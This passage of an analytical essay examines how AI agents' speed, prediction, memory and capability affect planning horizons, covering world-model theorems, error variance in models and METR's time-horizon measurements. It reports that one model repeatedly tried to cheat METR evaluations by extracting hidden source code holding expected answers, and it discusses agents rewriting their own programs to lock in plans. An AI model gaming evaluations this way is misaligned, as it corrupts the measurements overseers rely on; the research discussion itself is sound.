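A faster agent also takes more steps in a day. Suppose an agent discounts by a factor of 0.9 a day and goes from one step a day to a hundred. Its effective horizon rises from 10 steps to about 950, but these still cover roughly ten days. A seven-step search that used to reach a week ahead now reaches less than two hours. To look as far ahead as before, the agent has to plan in larger steps or rely more on its estimate of what comes later.

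### Cheaper thinking

More computing power deepens a search only slowly unless pruning also improves. With five options per step, a thousandfold increase adds about four steps, or about ten if the agent can safely narrow the options to two.

Faster thinking should also make an agent plan more carefully, provided its other work doesn't speed up as much. The researcher's careful two-hour schedule was better than her quick rule only if an hour of her time was worth less than about 5.5. If she plans ten times faster, that limit rises to about 55. But if she does everything else ten times faster too, an hour of her time is worth ten times as much, and she makes the same choice as before.

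An agent that can think quickly may also keep its plans for less time. In the example with vanishing targets, when the world changed fast, quick checks made it worthwhile to reconsider at every step. An agent that reconsiders this often gets better results, though it looks less committed to any one plan.

### Better prediction

Greater accuracy lengthens the useful horizon much more than greater computing power does. If an agent raises its accuracy from 98 to 99 per cent per step, the distance at which its predictions are more likely to be right than wrong doubles, from 34 steps to 68. Doubling its computing power would add less than half a step to the depth of a full search with five options at each step. The more accurate agent also has less reason to plan with a discount factor below its true one. It still can't search 68 steps exhaustively, so it needs subgoals or good estimates to benefit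 fully from its accuracy.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result in the opposite direction, that success at long tasks implies accurate knowledge. They consider an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and with fixed probabilities for what follows each action. A goal is a series of subgoals to reach in order, or a choice between several such series. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest series. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

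Now let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. An experimenter who can only give the agent goals and see how it acts can estimate P with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The proof makes the agent choose between two bets. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 70 per cent of the time. The experimenter gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: begin with action A and then have the door open at most k times in 100 presses, or begin with action B and have it open more than k times. A competent agent begins with B if k is 50 and with A if k is 90. It switches somewhere near 70, which reveals the probability. A longer series of presses gives a more precise estimate.

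The table shows the largest possible error when P is 0.5.

| Depth of goals | Agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent | Agent succeeds at least 10% as often |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

So even an agent that performs far below its best must have an accurate model of its world if it can sometimes reach very deep goals. The depth is essential, because Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover even rough probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes.

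The method was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents with more training could handle deeper goals, and the average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the goal depth. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their situation. The guarantee is weaker for agents that act partly at random. For an outcome with a probability of 0.5, goals of depth 101 and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the largest possible error rises from 0.07 to about 0.12.

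The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information needed to predict the world, but Richens and colleagues point out that it does not show that the agent uses this information to plan. Depth is the number of subgoals that an agent can reach in order, and an agent could in principle reach a hundred of them through well-practised reactions, without simulating any. The experimenter also supplies all the goals, so an agent that can reach deep goals on request may have no distant goals of its own.

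### Better memory

An agent that remembers exactly where it left off can switch between goals more freely. The manager in Seshadri and Shapira's model did best to build up slack in her short-term work because each interruption set her long-term project back. If interruptions did not set it back, she could deal with each small problem as it arose. But however good her memory, a worker who alternates between two projects still finishes the first one later than if she had completed it before starting the second.

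Memory also lets an agent keep to a plan when its goals discount the future at different rates, because it has to store only one number per goal. The goals still conflict. If the agent that chooses between work and play becomes twice as good at both, it still puts off work every day. If only its work improves, so that a day of work is worth more than a day of play, it works every day. The agent then looks more disciplined, but its goals discount at the same rates as before, and it would put off work again if a more attractive kind of play became available.

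### Why spare capacity may not grow

At twice her old speed, the researcher has 32 per cent of her time to spare. People who assign work have a reason to give it to whoever can do the most with it, so her university may notice this and ask her to teach a second course like the first. That course would need 33 per cent of her time, bringing the total to 101 per cent, and her activities would begin to decline again, though very slowly.

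Competition can have the same effect. If the standing of her laboratory and journal depends on what others produce, and the others have also doubled their speed, a week of neglect may do twice as much damage. If this is true of all three activities, they again need 108 per cent of her time, and they decline twice as fast as they originally did.

Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's own data, describes how OpenAI's researchers used coding agents as the agents improved. In March, the agents completed 23 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By the autumn they completed 46 per cent, and their success rate on tasks of four to eight hours had risen from 13 to 35 per cent. The work that agents did per researcher each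 day rose from half a working day to 5.7 working days, and by mid-October more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once.

The recorded working week of OpenAI's safety and alignment staff nevertheless grew by 77 per cent between January and September. The company attributes this partly to a security incident in July, so the agents may have had little to do with it. OpenAI also competes fiercely with other AI companies, so one would expect its staff to fill any time they save with more work.

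### Intelligence and patience

In most of the models, the theorist sets the discount factor, so greater capability should not change it. Among people, however, intelligence and discounting are related. Shamosh and Gray (2008), in *Delay discounting and intelligence*, combined 26 results from 24 studies and found that more intelligent people tended to discount delayed rewards less, with an average correlation of −0.23.

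The relation is weak, with intelligence accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in discounting. If both traits are normally distributed, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people will also be the more patient about 57 per cent of the time. The correlation was even smaller in studies where chance affected what people were paid.

In *Individual differences in delay discounting*, Shamosh, DeYoung and colleagues used memory tests and brain scans to investigate whether working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, might help explain the relation between intelligence and patience. Other psychologists have since found that university students who are more patient tend to score higher on tests of executive functions, such as self-control and mental flexibility, and to think more about future consequences.

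The models suggest that intelligent people could act more patiently without caring more about the future than others do. People who predict less well may sensibly plan with a lower discount factor, and so act as if they were impatient. Someone who is good at arithmetic is also more likely to notice that $110 next month is an excellent return on $100. Income could matter too, since people who earn more can more easily afford to wait. None of these studies raised a person's intelligence and then measured her patience again, which is the comparison needed to support a prediction about more capable agents.

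### Consistent preferences

Language models' stated preferences become more consistent as the models get larger. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, presenting each pair in both orders. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. Larger models had firmer preferences and were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced one less than 1 per cent of the time.

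One would expect this if cycles arise because a limited agent attends to different considerations in different comparisons. But the experiment tests consistency at one moment. The agent that puts off work every day would pass it, since its rankings conflict only from one day to the next. A model could rank 500 outcomes perfectly and still abandon its plans. It also risks nothing by choosing between two sentences, whereas an agent pursuing one goal gives up effort it could have spent on another.

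### Are the errors of larger models more systematic?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at consistency in what models do, by studying their mistakes. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its error is all bias. If its answers vary from run to run, part of the error is variance. The total is

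error = bias² + variance,

and they call the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. One reason is that models reason longer about harder questions. But when the researchers compared long and short runs on the same question, variance still made up a larger share of the error in the long runs, which were about as accurate as the short ones.

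Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. Making these networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that they improved faster at identifying the target than at moving toward it consistently.

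Error-incoherence can rise even when a model becomes more predictable in practice. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.10, and a large one has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.06. Error-incoherence rises from 50 to 75 per cent, although the large model has less of both kinds of error.

Variance is also the easier kind of error to reduce. Averaging ten of the large model's answers lowers its variance to 0.006 and its error-incoherence to 23 per cent. Averaging works for exam questions but not for actions an agent can take only once, such as sending an email or deleting a file. A larger reasoning budget also slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models had more room to catch their own mistakes.

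Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently instead of steadily pursuing the wrong goal. Their experiments support this for tasks like those they used, which had clear right answers and, in their view, no serious mismatch between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. With such a mismatch, a model may well pursue the wrong goal consistently, and they acknowledge that this bias could dominate as other errors shrink. The language models they tested also date from 2025.

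Error-incoherence does not measure how many goals an agent has. An agent that pursued one distant goal unsteadily would score high, while one that reliably divided its time among six goals would score low.

### METR's time horizon

The most widely quoted evidence that AI agents can handle longer work comes from METR, a research group in Berkeley, which publishes a "time horizon" for each model. This is a fifth meaning of "horizon", separate from the four that apply to planning. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert would take on tasks that the agent has a given chance, usually 50 per cent, of completing. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred software tasks, runs each agent six times on every task, and fits a curve that relates success to human working time.

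Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these figures:

| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. METR added a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026, but warned that the tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR counted the model's many attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Twelve hours is therefore about the highest usable figure, and it is only a rough estimate.

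An agent's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person, is different from how far ahead it plans. Suppose an agent never looks ahead and has a 0.1 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work. It will complete half of all tasks that take a person 11.6 hours. If its chance of a mistake halves, its time horizon doubles to 23 hours, although it still never looks ahead. Conversely, a chess puzzle may require a search of ten plies but take an expert two minutes. An agent that could solve such puzzles but did little else well would look far ahead and have a short time horizon.

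METR warns against reading the figure as the time an agent can work alone, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Length is also only part of what makes a task hard for an agent. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If long tasks were hard only because they give an agent more chances to make a mistake, GPT-5's success rate would vary less between tasks of similar length.

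For the division of effort among goals, the choice of tasks matters even more. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real ones. None of the original tasks involved other agents, few required making good use of a limited resource, and very few penalized mistakes. An agent with a 12-hour horizon on such tasks has shown that it can finish one well-defined job, but it has not had to decide how much of its time the job deserved.

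Real research seems to be harder for agents than METR's figures suggest. OpenAI's agents failed more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such figures that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate how long a real research task agents can complete. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may choose harder ones as the agents improve.

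Other evidence points the opposite way. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a 2026 post by a member of METR's staff, notes that agents have written a browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. The post calls both tasks very well specified. Tests can show whether a compiler works correctly, so an agent can find its mistakes by running tests and needs to foresee few of them.

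METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, covered in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models are still improving quickly on tasks where a program can check the answer, but lag on tasks where success takes judgment. When models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff considered none of them useful. An agent with several goals needs this kind of judgment, because no program can check whether the agent has put its effort into the right goal.

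### Does capability lead to a single long-term aim?

There is a good theoretical argument that greater capability might lead an agent to commit itself to a long-term plan. On the first day, the agent that chooses between work and play values its best plan at 3.20 and what it will do at 1.00. It would therefore give up as much as 2.2, or more than four days of play, for a reliable way to make its later self keep to the plan. A more capable agent is better at predicting its own lapses and has more ways to prevent them. It might rewrite part of its own program, or hand the work to an assistant with fixed instructions. It would then behave like an agent with a single long-term plan.

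The argument requires that the later self cannot undo the arrangement, but greater capability also makes the later self better able to undo it. The argument also applies only to agents whose goals conflict over time in this way and who are free to change themselves. An agent that keeps several goals above a minimum and has time to spare gains little by subordinating them all to one.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may be less unified, because very few of the ways a complex system can behave amount to pursuing one fixed goal. Training a system to do so takes considerable effort, and may become harder as the system learns to do more things. Small errors also add up over a long task unless something corrects them. But developers put considerable effort into training agents to finish long tasks, and the growth in METR's figures suggests that agents have become better at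 correcting errors. These changes make agents steadier within a task, but do not show that they carry any aim from one task to the next.

A direct test would give small and large models from the same family the same two goals and the same number of steps, then compare what each planned at the start with what it later did. Theories of bounded rationality predict that the result will depend on why an agent abandons its plan. If it does so because it misjudged how long the work would take, a larger model that predicts better should abandon its plan less often. If it does so because it discounts the future more steeply for one goal than for the other, the larger model should abandon its plan just as often, unless it has found a way to commit itself to the plan.
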